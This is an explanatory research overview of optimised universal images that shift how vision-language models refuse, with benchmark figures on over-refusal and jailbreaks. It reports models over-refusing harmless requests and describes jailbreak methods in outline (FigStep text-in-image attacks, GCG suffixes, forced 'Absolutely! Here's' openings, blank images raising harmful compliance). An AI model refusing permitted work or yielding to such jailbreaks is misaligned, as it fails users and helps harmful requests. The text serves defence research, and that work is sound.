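# Optimised universal inputs that adjust when AI models refuse

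## What is a universal perturbation, and which two refusal errors is it meant to correct?

A universal perturbation is one fixed input, or one fixed change to an input, optimised to have the same kind of effect on many different requests. The idea comes from image recognition, where adding a single faint pattern of noise to almost any photograph could make a classifier mislabel it. With a language model, the fixed input may be a picture or a string of text that accompanies every user's request. It can be optimised to make the model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. Papers often call such methods training-free, although someone still has to optimise the input on example data.

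A chat model can get a refusal wrong in two ways. It can answer a harmful request, as an early open model from the company Mistral did when Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, asked it for the recipe of an illegal drug. Or it can refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, but the verb sounds violent. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 complaint on Hacker News that Claude 2.1, a model from Anthropic, refused to help with this. Harmless requests that sound alarming are called borderline requests. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models overfit to vocabulary. A word like "killing" probably appeared mostly in unsafe sentences during safety training, so the model reacts to the word and misses how the rest of the sentence changes its meaning.

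Someone can also cause the first error deliberately with a jailbreak, an input written or optimised to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

### Why one threshold cannot fix both errors

Suppose a model gave each request x a harm score s(x) and refused whenever the score reached a threshold t. Real models have no such dial in plain sight, but the simplification helps. The two error rates are then:

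- harmful requests answered: P(s(x) < t, given that x is harmful)
- harmless requests refused: P(s(x) ≥ t, given that x is harmless)

Lowering t reduces the first rate but increases the second, and raising t does the reverse. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no value of t eliminates both errors. Reducing both rates at once requires changing the scores themselves, so that the Python question scores lower while the drug recipe still scores high.

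Measurements on real models largely match this picture. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The same trade-off appears across releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Between the first and last releases tested, refusals of difficult safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

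These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the correlation across them may not hold for every model. The trade-off between the two errors also varies. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) telling models to be safe as well as helpful, GPT-3.5-turbo refused roughly 35 percentage points more toxic prompts and 55 points more harmless ones. Mistral's large model refused about 20 points more toxic prompts and only about 10 points more harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the small Mistral model, where a safety prompt raised outright refusals from 23.5% to 87.5% on unsafe questions and from 0.8% to 9.6% on safe ones. A system prompt is already a fixed input attached to every request, but these prompts were written by people and not optimised to reduce both errors.

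### Changing behaviour through the input

Much of the work on optimised inputs uses vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of them. Six consist of an existing language model with a vision encoder added, and the other four handled both kinds of input from their release. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, often called visual tokens by analogy with text tokens, which are word pieces. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 256 visual tokens, according to *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Visual and text tokens then pass through the same layers, so a picture can alter how the model processes the words beside it.

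Optimising such a picture borrows the machinery of training. Ordinary training computes, for every weight, how a small change would alter the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. One can freeze the weights and compute the same thing for the input instead. This gradient with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The optimiser moves all pixels a small step against the gradient, recomputes it and repeats. For a universal input δ the quantity to minimise is an average over many requests:

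(1/n) Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ, δ), yᵢ )

Here f is the frozen model, xᵢ the i-th training request, yᵢ the reply wanted for it, and L the loss. To correct both refusal errors, yᵢ is a refusal when xᵢ is harmful and a useful answer when it is not. The input is universal because the same δ must work for every request. Pixels suit this procedure because their values vary almost continuously. Text is harder to optimise because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts, so methods that optimise text need a workaround.

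All this requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights and gradients. Users of a hosted commercial model normally have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. An input optimised on an open model may still affect a closed one, which researchers call transfer.

Until 2017, adversarial examples needed new noise for each photograph. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) then computed a single barely visible pattern that made leading image classifiers mislabel most natural images. Patterns computed on one network often fooled others too. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, used an optimised pattern to give a classifier a new task without changing its weights. They placed the pattern around small images of another kind and reinterpreted the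 output labels, so that a network trained to name everyday objects recognised handwritten digits or counted squares. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes optimised patches and textures that, when added to an object, made classifiers recognise it more reliably, even in poor conditions.

An optimised input can redirect or help a model as well as break it. The procedure is nearly the same in each case, except for which output the loss rewards. An input can therefore be optimised for better refusals, and the same technique can produce jailbreaks.

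### Test sets and judges

The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests in a test set that the model refuses. It should be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. Six test sets recur in this literature.

- XSTest has 250 safe questions of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about video games, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them by small edits ("kill a person" for "kill a Python process").
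- OKTest has 300 harmless requests that contain sensitive terms.
- The hard set of OR-Bench, or OR-1k, has about 1,000 safe prompts that several large or recent models refused when Cui and colleagues built it.
- MOSSBench has 300 harmless requests, collected by hand, that combine an image with text.
- MM-SafetyBench, from Liu and colleagues (2024), pairs harmful questions with images that relate to them.
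- FigStep, from Gong and colleagues (2025), is an attack as much as a test set: the harmful instruction appears as lettering in an image, and the accompanying text innocently asks the model to complete the list it sees there.

The OR-Bench prompts call for a little caution. A language model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each into five milder ones, and three other models voted on which of these were safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the candidates were toxic, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed would still be toxic. The hard set is a larger source of distortion because they chose prompts for it that models had already refused. As they acknowledge, this makes its refusal rates much higher than an ordinary user would see.

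Measuring refusal rates also requires deciding what counts as a refusal. A simple method is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The alternative is to have another language model read the request and the reply and classify them. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with annotation by hand. Phrase matching marked GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry for the loss. Over all safe questions, phrase matching put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, compared with 8.4% from hand annotation (counting partial refusals) and 6.4% with GPT-4 as judge.

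Phrase matching can also undercount refusals. By hand count, the unguarded Mistral model fully or partly refused 36% of unsafe questions, but phrase matching gave a rate of only 7.5%, presumably because that model words its refusals differently. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave 27.5%, though it declined to classify eleven of the worst replies. Both automatic methods still ranked the models in the same order as the hand count. Cui and colleagues used phrase matching for their full set of 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 for the smaller sets, and found that the two methods differed by no more than 2.4 points on the two models they report.

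The phrase list can also bias the results. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses the refusal detector from VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models, and points out that its list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction". Helpful but careful answers contain such phrases, so the reported over-refusal rates are upper bounds. Some papers mix the two kinds of judge. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with an Image* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Magic Image, a single optimised picture meant to correct both errors. It searches for refusal phrases in replies to harmless requests, but for jailbreaks it uses HarmBench, a framework that assesses whether a reply is harmful, and counts every reply without harmful content as a successful refusal. An irrelevant or garbled reply would therefore count as a success if the request was a jailbreak, and would not be counted as a refusal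 if the request was harmless.

### How common over-refusal is in vision-language models

Over-refusal is rare on plainly neutral questions. On borderline requests, the rate ranges from almost zero to more than half, and it depends heavily on the model and on what the attached image contains.

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) make the broadest comparison across developers in *DUAL-Bench*. They gave 18 models an image of a written instruction and the request "Describe the image." When the instruction in the image was harmless, 17 of the 18 refused less than 2% of the time. When it was harmful, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the requests, Llama 4 Scout 70.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 20.9%, while GPT-5 and Pixtral-12B each refused 2.8%. Model size did not explain the differences, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the developers' safety policies.

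Not all of these refusals are errors, however. A reply that gives a warning and then describes the image counts as a refusal, even though it is the benchmark's ideal reply. The human baseline therefore scores 100% on both refusals and ideal replies. Subtracting the ideal replies lowers GPT-5-Nano's refusal rate from 14.5% to 1.6% but barely changes GPT-4.1's. Ren and colleagues also concede that refusing to describe such an image is a valid design choice. The figures show how differently developers treat doubtful cases, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary photographs lead to refusals.

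Newer tests better separate the effect of the picture from that of the question. Li and colleagues asked ten open models harmless questions, with and without an unrelated image. The models refused 0.9% to 6.1% of the questions without an image, 3.5% to 41.6% with a harmful picture, and 10.6% to 59.9% with harmful text rendered as an image. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal rates on MOSSBench of 15.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.3% for VisionReasoner-7B. They then further trained each model, in two variants, to refuse harmful requests. Over-refusal rose to between 24.7% and 27.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and between 9.0% and 13.0% for VisionReasoner-7B, even though the training data included harmless examples meant to prevent this.

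Even a blank image can affect how a model responds. Zhang and colleagues attached one blank white image to every request and changed nothing else. The table gives percentages without and with the image, each based on 100 prompts.

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
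| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

A blank image added to every request is an unoptimised universal input. On the first three models, it acts much like a lower threshold t, with fewer harmful answers but many more false refusals. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in false refusals. The effect is not general. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Among the open models, borderline refusals barely changed in three, but rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B from a starting level already above 50%. Pixtral-12B was one of those three, yet the blank image raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 48% to 81%.

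## How is a single image optimised to correct both errors?

A blank image can change how often a model refuses, but nobody chooses whether refusals rise or fall. Xia and colleagues gain some control over this by optimising the pixels of their Magic Image, which accompanies every text request.

The idea came from a pilot test, which showed that a plain white picture can change how often a model refuses. On LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, an open vision-language model with about seven billion weights, the picture reduced both errors without any optimisation. Refusals of borderline requests fell from 14.8% to 10.5%, and refusals of jailbreaks rose from 36.7% to 45.3%. The picture did not clearly improve both rates on two other open models. InternVL2.5-4B's refusals of OR-1k prompts fell from 51.8% to 12.1%, but its refusals of hand-written jailbreaks also fell, from 89.6% to 74.5%. Qwen2-VL-7B refused fewer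 OR-1k prompts but slightly more of the safe XSTest questions.

### Collecting the requests and the wanted replies

The method uses requests that the model currently gets wrong, each paired with the reply it should have given. For the harmful half, Xia and colleagues drew 200 prompts from ten categories of a collection of hand-written jailbreaks. One prompt in the collection is a request for instructions on pirating software, with an instruction to start the reply with "Absolutely! Here's". For the harmless half, they took about 200 borderline prompts, a random fifth of OR-1k. For training, they kept only the borderline prompts that the model refused and the jailbreaks that it answered.

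They describe the filter for jailbreaks inconsistently. In the text they select jailbreaks the model clearly refused, but in the formula they select those it answered. The formula fits the purpose better, because a jailbreak the model already refuses leaves little to correct.

The filter also gives each model different training data. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral refuses about 13% of OR-1k without a picture, and Qwen2-VL refuses about 80%. If Xia and colleagues filtered after drawing their 200 prompts, roughly 26 borderline prompts would remain for LLaVA and 160 for Qwen2-VL.

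Each remaining request then needs a target, the reply the optimiser will push the model towards. For a jailbreak, the target is a refusal, which Xia and colleagues get by combining the jailbreak with a prompt that steers towards refusal and sending both to another language model. For a borderline request, the target is a useful answer, which they get by adding an invented context that makes the harmless meaning plain. In their example, a user asking about killing a Python process adds that they are a beginner in programming, and the model explains that pressing Ctrl+C will do it.

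The prompting techniques come from earlier work on text-only language models. Ray and Bhalani (2024), in *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, gave four models the safe questions of XSTest, and the models refused about a quarter of them. Adding context turned 96% of Command R+'s refusals into answers, and 88% of Phi-3's. Showing Llama 2 a few examples of good replies before the question did the same for 90% of its refusals. Ray and Bhalani did not try to correct cases where the models answered unsafe prompts. Invented contexts are also a common way to jailbreak a model, so this way of producing targets is only safe for requests that someone has already labelled harmless.

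During optimisation, the model receives the picture and the question without the extra context, but the target is still the answer to the fuller question. Because the picture is the same for every question, it can only change how the model treats borderline requests in general, not supply information about Python in particular.

### The two-part loss

Write δ for the picture, as before. Let x₁ be a harmful request with target refusal y₁, and x₂ a borderline request with target answer y₂. The loss for this pair is

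L(δ) = λ₁ ℓ(y₁ | x₁, δ) + λ₂ ℓ(y₂ | x₂, δ), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much each kind of error counts. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model finds the target reply. If the target y consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, then

ℓ(y | x, δ) = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, δ, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁).

P is the probability the frozen model assigns to the next target token, given the request, the image and the preceding target tokens. The loss is zero if P is 1 for every target token, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. Xia and colleagues compare only the model's output with the target, whereas some other methods compute a loss on the model's internal activations.

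Because the loss counts every target token, the optimisation also depends on the targets' wording. A target from another language model may use phrases that the frozen model would rarely produce, so the image has to change the model's style as well as whether it refuses. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when a model's usual responses differ a lot from the targets. If the loss sums over tokens, as written here, a 200-token answer can also outweigh a 20-token refusal even when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. Averaging over tokens removes most of that imbalance, but they don't say whether they summed or averaged.

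The optimisation then runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting picture δ.
2. Take one harmful and one borderline request, with their targets.
3. Run the model on each request together with δ, and compute L(δ).
4. Compute the gradient g of L with respect to the pixels, and replace δ with δ − ηg, where η is the step size.
5. Move on to the next pair, and keep going through the data until the loss falls to a chosen threshold τ.

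The two requests in a pair can be unrelated. Pairing them ensures that every update is based on both errors, so a step that helps with jailbreaks also reflects any harm it does to the handling of borderline requests. The gradient passes back through the language model and the vision encoder, but only the pixels change.

### A worked example with one pixel

An invented example shows what a single step does. Suppose the picture has one pixel, and m is the change in its brightness, starting at 0. Suppose also that the model either refuses or answers, so that each target is a single choice. The log-odds of refusal are the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering. They are 0 at a 50% chance and positive above it. Let them be

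- −0.5 + m for the harmful request
- 0.2 − 0.6m for the harmless request.

At m = 0, the model refuses the harmful request 37.8% of the time and the harmless one 55.0% of the time. A brighter pixel makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful request and less likely to refuse the harmless one.

With cross-entropy, each request contributes to the gradient in proportion to how wrong the model is and how strongly the pixel affects its log-odds. The chance of wrongly answering the harmful request is 0.622, and the chance of wrongly refusing the harmless one is 0.550. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5 the gradient is therefore

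−0.5 × 0.622 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.550 × 0.6 ≈ −0.476.

Both terms are negative, so both requests favour a brighter pixel. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives m ≈ 0.476.

If the −0.6 were +0.6, a brighter pixel would raise refusals of both requests. The second term would change sign, and the gradient would shrink in magnitude to −0.311 + 0.165 ≈ −0.146. The smaller step would make the model refuse both requests more often.

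| | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 37.8% | 55.0% |
| After one step, effect on harmless request −0.6 | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| After one step, effect on harmless request +0.6 | 41.2% | 57.1% |

More steps widen the difference between the two cases. With −0.6, the two requests never conflict, and m keeps growing until the pixel reaches its maximum brightness. With +0.6, the optimiser settles at m ≈ 0.885, where the two terms cancel. The model then refuses the harmful request 59.5% of the time and the harmless one 67.5% of the time.

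With −0.6, the first step brightens the pixel whatever the weights are, but with +0.6 its direction depends on the weights. In that case, the pixel acts like the refusal threshold described earlier, so the weights determine which error the first step reduces. If λ₁ is below about 0.35, the first step darkens the pixel and both refusal rates fall. The two-part loss therefore rewards both corrections, but optimising it can't achieve both unless some change to the picture affects the two kinds of request differently. A real picture has many thousands of pixel values, so the optimiser has far more room to find such a change than in this example.

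### Gaps in the published description

Anyone reproducing the Magic Image from the paper would have to decide several details themselves, including which image to start from. Xia and colleagues start from a white image in their prose and from random noise in their algorithm, and they say the images for text requests were optimised from grey ones. They compared white, black, grey, noisy and natural starting images on LLaVA, and optimisation improved both refusal rates in every case. The starting image therefore seems to matter little to whether the method works on that model, but it is unclear which one produced the main results.

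The loss is also described in two ways. It is cross-entropy in the prose and a figure caption, but the printed algorithm computes the Euclidean distance between the model's output and the target. Cross-entropy is more likely, since it also appears in the explanation of the algorithm. The choice would affect the optimisation most where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmful request are −5, which is a 0.7% chance of refusal. In the one-pixel setting, the slope with respect to the log-odds is about 0.99 in size for cross-entropy, but only about 0.007 for the distance between the refusal probability and 1, so the optimiser would hardly move if it used the distance.

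Smaller errors and omissions add to the uncertainty. The algorithm adds a jailbreak loss to a term it never defines, presumably the loss on borderline requests. It lists Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step to its past gradients, but shows the plain update from step 4 above. As printed, it also compares the stopping threshold with the loss on the last pair alone, which could be an easy one. Xia and colleagues call the weights λ₁ and λ₂ dynamic but don't give their values or a rule for changing them. They also give no step size, threshold or image size, though the code repository they link to may contain these settings.

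The missing image size matters because size alone can change refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B borderline requests with blank square images. The model refused 54% of the requests without an image, 73% with a square 256 pixels wide, 76% at 512 pixels and 86% at 1,536. Filler text of about the same length in tokens did not raise refusals above 54%, so the longer input was not the cause. Xia and colleagues used older models, which may not be as sensitive to image size. Still, anyone repeating their experiment with an image of a different size could start from quite different refusal rates.

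### A separate picture or a change to the user's own

The method described so far suits text-only requests. The Magic Image takes the place of a user's picture. Nobody needs to recognise anything in it, so its pixels can take any value an image file allows.

When users send their own pictures, Xia and colleagues instead optimise one pattern of noise and add it to every picture, which makes it a universal perturbation in the older sense from image recognition. They say they reformulated the objective but don't print the new version. The obvious change is to replace δ in the loss with u + δ, where u is the user's picture, and to average over many different pictures. The task is harder because the same δ has to work whatever u shows and must leave u legible.

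The noise they found is nearly invisible in the examples they print, but they don't state a limit on how far a pixel may change or explain how one pattern fits pictures of different shapes. One of the tested models, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Qwen2-VL*, accepts images of any resolution, so fitting the noise to a picture requires stretching or cropping one of them.

Xia and colleagues trained this variant on a fifth of MOSSBench, about 60 pairs of image and text. Every request in MOSSBench is harmless, and they name no harmful pairs that could have supplied the refusal half of the loss. For this variant, they also report only how often the model refused harmless requests. A pattern that just made the model refuse less would do well on that test, so the evidence that one image can correct both errors has to come from the standalone picture.

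### What "training-free" leaves out

In their preprint, Xia and colleagues describe the method as working "without parameter updates". This description is accurate and narrower than "training-free", because making the image still requires much of what training requires.

Optimising the image requires white-box access, so only the developer or someone running an open model on their own hardware can do it. Attaching the finished image requires no special access. The optimisation takes fewer computing resources than retraining because it updates one image rather than billions of weights, but every step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards.

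The method also needs labelled examples, and errors in the labels carry over into the targets. If a harmful prompt is labelled "harmless", the optimiser will work towards a useful answer to it. Cui and colleagues checked the kind of model vote that produced the labels in OR-1k and found that it passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe, compared with 8% for human experts. They estimate that 1.8% of the prompts accepted by the vote are toxic. At that rate, a training set of 200 would contain three or four toxic prompts. The share could well be higher in OR-1k, because prompts entered this hard set by being refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. The labels also depend on which models vote. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but left it out because it was too conservative.

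The filtering and optimisation also have to be repeated for each model, because the filter selects that model's mistakes and the gradient passes through its weights. A new release would probably need at least a fresh test, and perhaps a new image. Xia and colleagues expect little benefit from any image on a model that reacts weakly to images. In the preprint, they also propose making a different Magic Image for the standards of each culture, legal system or group of users. Each standard would need its own labelled examples and a separate optimisation run on every model, and their experiments test only one standard.

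The last drawback is that every request, even a ten-word question, now includes a picture whose visual tokens the model has to process. The number of tokens depends on the model and the image size. In Qwen2-VL, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 66 tokens, according to Wang and colleagues. The encoder cuts the image into 256 patches, merges each block of four into one token, and adds a marker at either end. LLaVA-v1.6 encodes a large image as up to five separate views of 576 tokens each, which makes 2,880 tokens by the count in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the computation needed to run vision-language models to the number of visual tokens.

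A provider can avoid part of this computation because the standalone picture never changes. It can run the vision encoder once and store the result. If the picture comes before the user's text, the provider can also store what the language model computes for the picture's tokens and reuse it for every request. The tokens would still take up room in the model's context, and the model would still have to process them when generating each new word of a reply. If the provider instead adds noise to users' own pictures, it can't reuse stored results because every picture is different, but the noise adds no tokens because the user was already sending a picture.

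## How well does the single image work?

Xia and colleagues tested seven open models, each with its own optimised image. With the image, every model on average refused fewer borderline requests and more jailbreaks. The gain on jailbreaks is large only for the two LLaVA models, and on one of them a plain white image produces about a third of the gain.

### How the tests worked

The main experiments use LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. Shorter comparisons also cover Qwen2.5-VL, smaller versions of Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, and a LLaVA model built on the language model Vicuna instead of Mistral.

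Each model received three sets of borderline requests: OKTest, the safe questions from XSTest, and the four-fifths of OR-1k that Xia and colleagues did not use for training. The training data contained nothing from OKTest or XSTest, so results on those two sets show whether the effect extends to harmless requests from other collections.

There were also three sets of jailbreaks, two of which contain 200 hand-written prompts each. The third comes from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find text that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to it. Most of the reported GCG rates are multiples of 1/134, so this set probably has 134 prompts. None of the image's training prompts came from GCG.

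Xia and colleagues describe the split of the hand-written jailbreaks in two incompatible ways. In the appendix, they count 27 kinds, but the split they describe would require 37, with ten for the training prompts, the other 17 for the first test set, and a further ten "independent categories" for the second. In the main text, they use 20 kinds, ten for training and ten for a transfer test, which implies that the first test set uses the same kinds as the training data. The discrepancy matters little for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, where refusals rose by 20.0 points on the first test set and 21.5 on the second.

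### Refusals before and after

The table gives mean refusal rates in per cent, without an image and with the Magic Image. Each mean weights three test sets equally, whatever their size.

| Model | Borderline requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | 14.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 65.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.5 → 21.2 | 85.3 → 88.2 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 27.5 → 2.9 | 91.2 → 91.8 |
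| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna | 9.3 → 4.0 | 45.3 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.1 → 14.1 | 85.8 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 35.6 → 14.6 | 60.1 → 64.7 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 25.6 → 8.5 | 85.1 → 86.8 |

The reduction in over-refusal is the more consistent result, and it extends beyond the collection used for training. Qwen2-VL-7B's refusals fell from 27.2% to 5.6% on XSTest and from 26.3% to 8.7% on OKTest. On OR-1k itself they fell from 80.1% to 49.2%, so the model still refused about half of the harmless prompts. The three main models refused only 2% to 5% of ordinary questions without the image and 0.5% to 2% with it.

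On LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, more than half of the gain in jailbreak refusals comes from the GCG prompts, where the refusal rate rose from 14.2% to 59.0%. This is encouraging because the image was not optimised on such prompts. But with the image attached, the model still answered about a third of all jailbreaks.

Most of the other models had less room to improve, since they already refused at least 85% of the jailbreaks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-VL-2B started at 60.1% and gained only 4.6 points. The filter on the training data may have contributed, because a model that refuses nine out of ten jailbreaks would have only about 20 of the 200 left to learn from.

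### Which differences could be noise

A model with a true refusal rate of 90% will usually score between about 86% and 94% on a test of 200 prompts, so InternVL2.5-4B's gain of 0.6 points on jailbreaks is far too small to distinguish from no change.

The results for Qwen2-VL-7B are less clear. With the image, it refused 11 more prompts in the first hand-written set, two more in the second and about three more from GCG. The strength of the first result depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. If 11 changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed back, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in a thousand tests. If 25 changed to a refusal and 14 changed to an answer, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in nine tests. Xia and colleagues report only the totals. Zhang and colleagues' study of blank images gives both counts for most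 of its comparisons, so readers can check how easily chance could explain them.

The small gains are at least consistent in direction. Across seven models and three jailbreak sets, refusals rose in 20 of 21 comparisons and stayed level in the other. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same prompts recur across models, but a small real gain seems more likely than none.

Results also vary somewhat between optimisation runs. Xia and colleagues optimised five images for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, each from a different starting picture. The images gave jailbreak refusal rates between 61.5% and 64.5%, and borderline refusal rates between 4.6% and 6.7%. The three-point spread on jailbreaks is small compared with LLaVA's gain of nearly 29 points, but about as large as Qwen2-VL-7B's whole gain.

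The amount of training data mattered much more for Qwen2-VL-7B than for LLaVA. With a fifth of the data, LLaVA's borderline refusals fell to 5.9% and its jailbreak refusals rose to 62.8%, which is close to the full effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's borderline refusals fell only to 38.2%, and its jailbreak refusals slipped to 83.8%, slightly below the rate with no image. Its borderline rate was 28.5% with four-fifths of the data and 23.5% with all of it, so a larger training set might have helped further. (The last figure should match the 21.2% in the table above. Xia and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

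### How much comes from attaching any image

Comparing the Magic Image with no image combines the effect of giving the model a picture with the effect of optimising that picture. Adding a plain white image to the comparison separates the two. The table gives mean refusal rates in per cent, and the optimised image for LLaVA is the one that started from white.

| Model and requests | No image | White image | Optimised image |
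|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, borderline | 14.8 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, jailbreaks | 36.7 | 45.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, borderline | 44.5 | 40.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, jailbreaks | 85.3 | 83.3 | 88.2 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, borderline | 27.5 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, jailbreaks | 91.2 | 78.7 | 91.8 |

On LLaVA, the unoptimised white image accounts for about a third of the gain on jailbreaks and almost half of the gain on borderline requests. White is the most helpful starting image for jailbreaks. An unoptimised random-noise image raised jailbreak refusals by only 1.5 points, about 6% of the gain after optimisation. On Qwen2-VL-7B, optimisation produces nearly all of the improvement.

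The results for InternVL2.5-4B change most when a white image is included in the comparison. Attaching a white image achieves about three-quarters of the Magic Image's reduction in over-refusal, but the model then answers 21.3% of the jailbreaks instead of 8.8%. The Magic Image reduces refusals of borderline prompts further and raises jailbreak refusals by 13 percentage points over the white image, to a level not detectably different from using no image. This increase over the white image is good evidence that the optimisation works.

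The effect of an unoptimised image is hard to predict. Qwen2-VL-7B is the only model on which both teams compared a white image with no image. Adding the white image reduced refusals of OR-1k prompts from 80.1% to 69.5% in Xia and colleagues' test, but increased them from 72% to 80% in Zhang and colleagues' test, although with 100 prompts that increase narrowly misses statistical significance. The tests differed in ways that could matter. Zhang and colleagues used the first 100 prompts of a file sorted by topic, so their prompts concern only deception and harassment. They also had a language model judge the replies, whereas Xia and colleagues searched for refusal phrases. The white images may also have differed in size.

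In the pilot experiment that inspired the Magic Image, a white picture made LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral safer. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 37% of harmful requests without an image and 76% with a blank one attached. Thirty-nine prompts changed from safe to harmful replies, and none changed from harmful to safe. For example, the model's reply to a request about phishing originally opened with a warning that this was illegal, but went straight to a detailed guide when the image was attached.

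Zou, Kang and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for this kind of failure in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025). They argue that adding a picture shifts the model's internal activations, and that part of the shift makes an unsafe request look safe to the model. This fits the older LLaVA and InternVL2.5-4B, but not LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral and several hosted models, which refuse more with a picture attached.

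Incidental features of an image can also affect how often a model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused borderline requests 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size. With an image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, it refused 30 points more often than with a blank image of the same shape, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 28 points more often. GPT-4o mini reacted almost identically to all of these images. A fair control for an optimised image is therefore an unoptimised one of the same size and similar appearance, tested on the same model. Xia and colleagues come closest to this on LLaVA, with five kinds of starting image, but they report only a white one for Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B.

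An image's effect can also depend on how the harmful request is worded. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 100 harmful requests in four formats, with and without a white image attached. The image lowered the share of successful attacks from 17% to 7% for plain wording and from 52% to 40% for requests written in set notation. For requests disguised as computer code, the share rose from 63% to 73%, a change just short of statistical significance. An average over several kinds of jailbreak, like the one Xia and colleagues use, could therefore hide opposite effects that cancel out.

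### Comparison with other defences

Xia and colleagues compare the Magic Image with four other methods that leave the original model's weights alone.

- Prompt is the approach of Ray and Bhalani, which adds context or a few examples to the user's request.
- Self-CD, from Shi and colleagues (2024), runs the model on parallel versions of the input and adjusts the probability of each next word according to how the outputs differ.
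- SCANS, from Cao and colleagues (2025), changes the activations in the model's middle layers to make refusal more or less likely, depending on the request.
- SafeDecoding, from Xu and colleagues (2024), combines the next-word probabilities of the original model with those of a second model that acts as a safety expert.

Xia and colleagues rank them by a safety-efficiency score, which is the mean refusal rate on jailbreaks minus the mean refusal rate on borderline requests. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that refuses everything or nothing would score 0.

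Many of the printed scores don't follow from the refusal rates beside them. In the main results, 16 of the 18 scores are wrong, mostly by a point or less. The table below gives the recalculated scores, with the printed ones in brackets.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B | LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.9 (20.9) | 40.7 (30.7) | 63.7 (63.7) | 36.0 (34.0) |
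| Prompt | 33.2 (26.2) | 45.8 (44.8) | 67.4 (67.7) | 47.3 (44.0) |
| Self-CD | 29.4 (29.7) | 25.1 (8.1) | 49.2 (49.8) | 34.2 (34.8) |
| SCANS | 29.6 (29.6) | 39.8 (39.1) | 45.6 (42.6) | 83.9 (83.9) |
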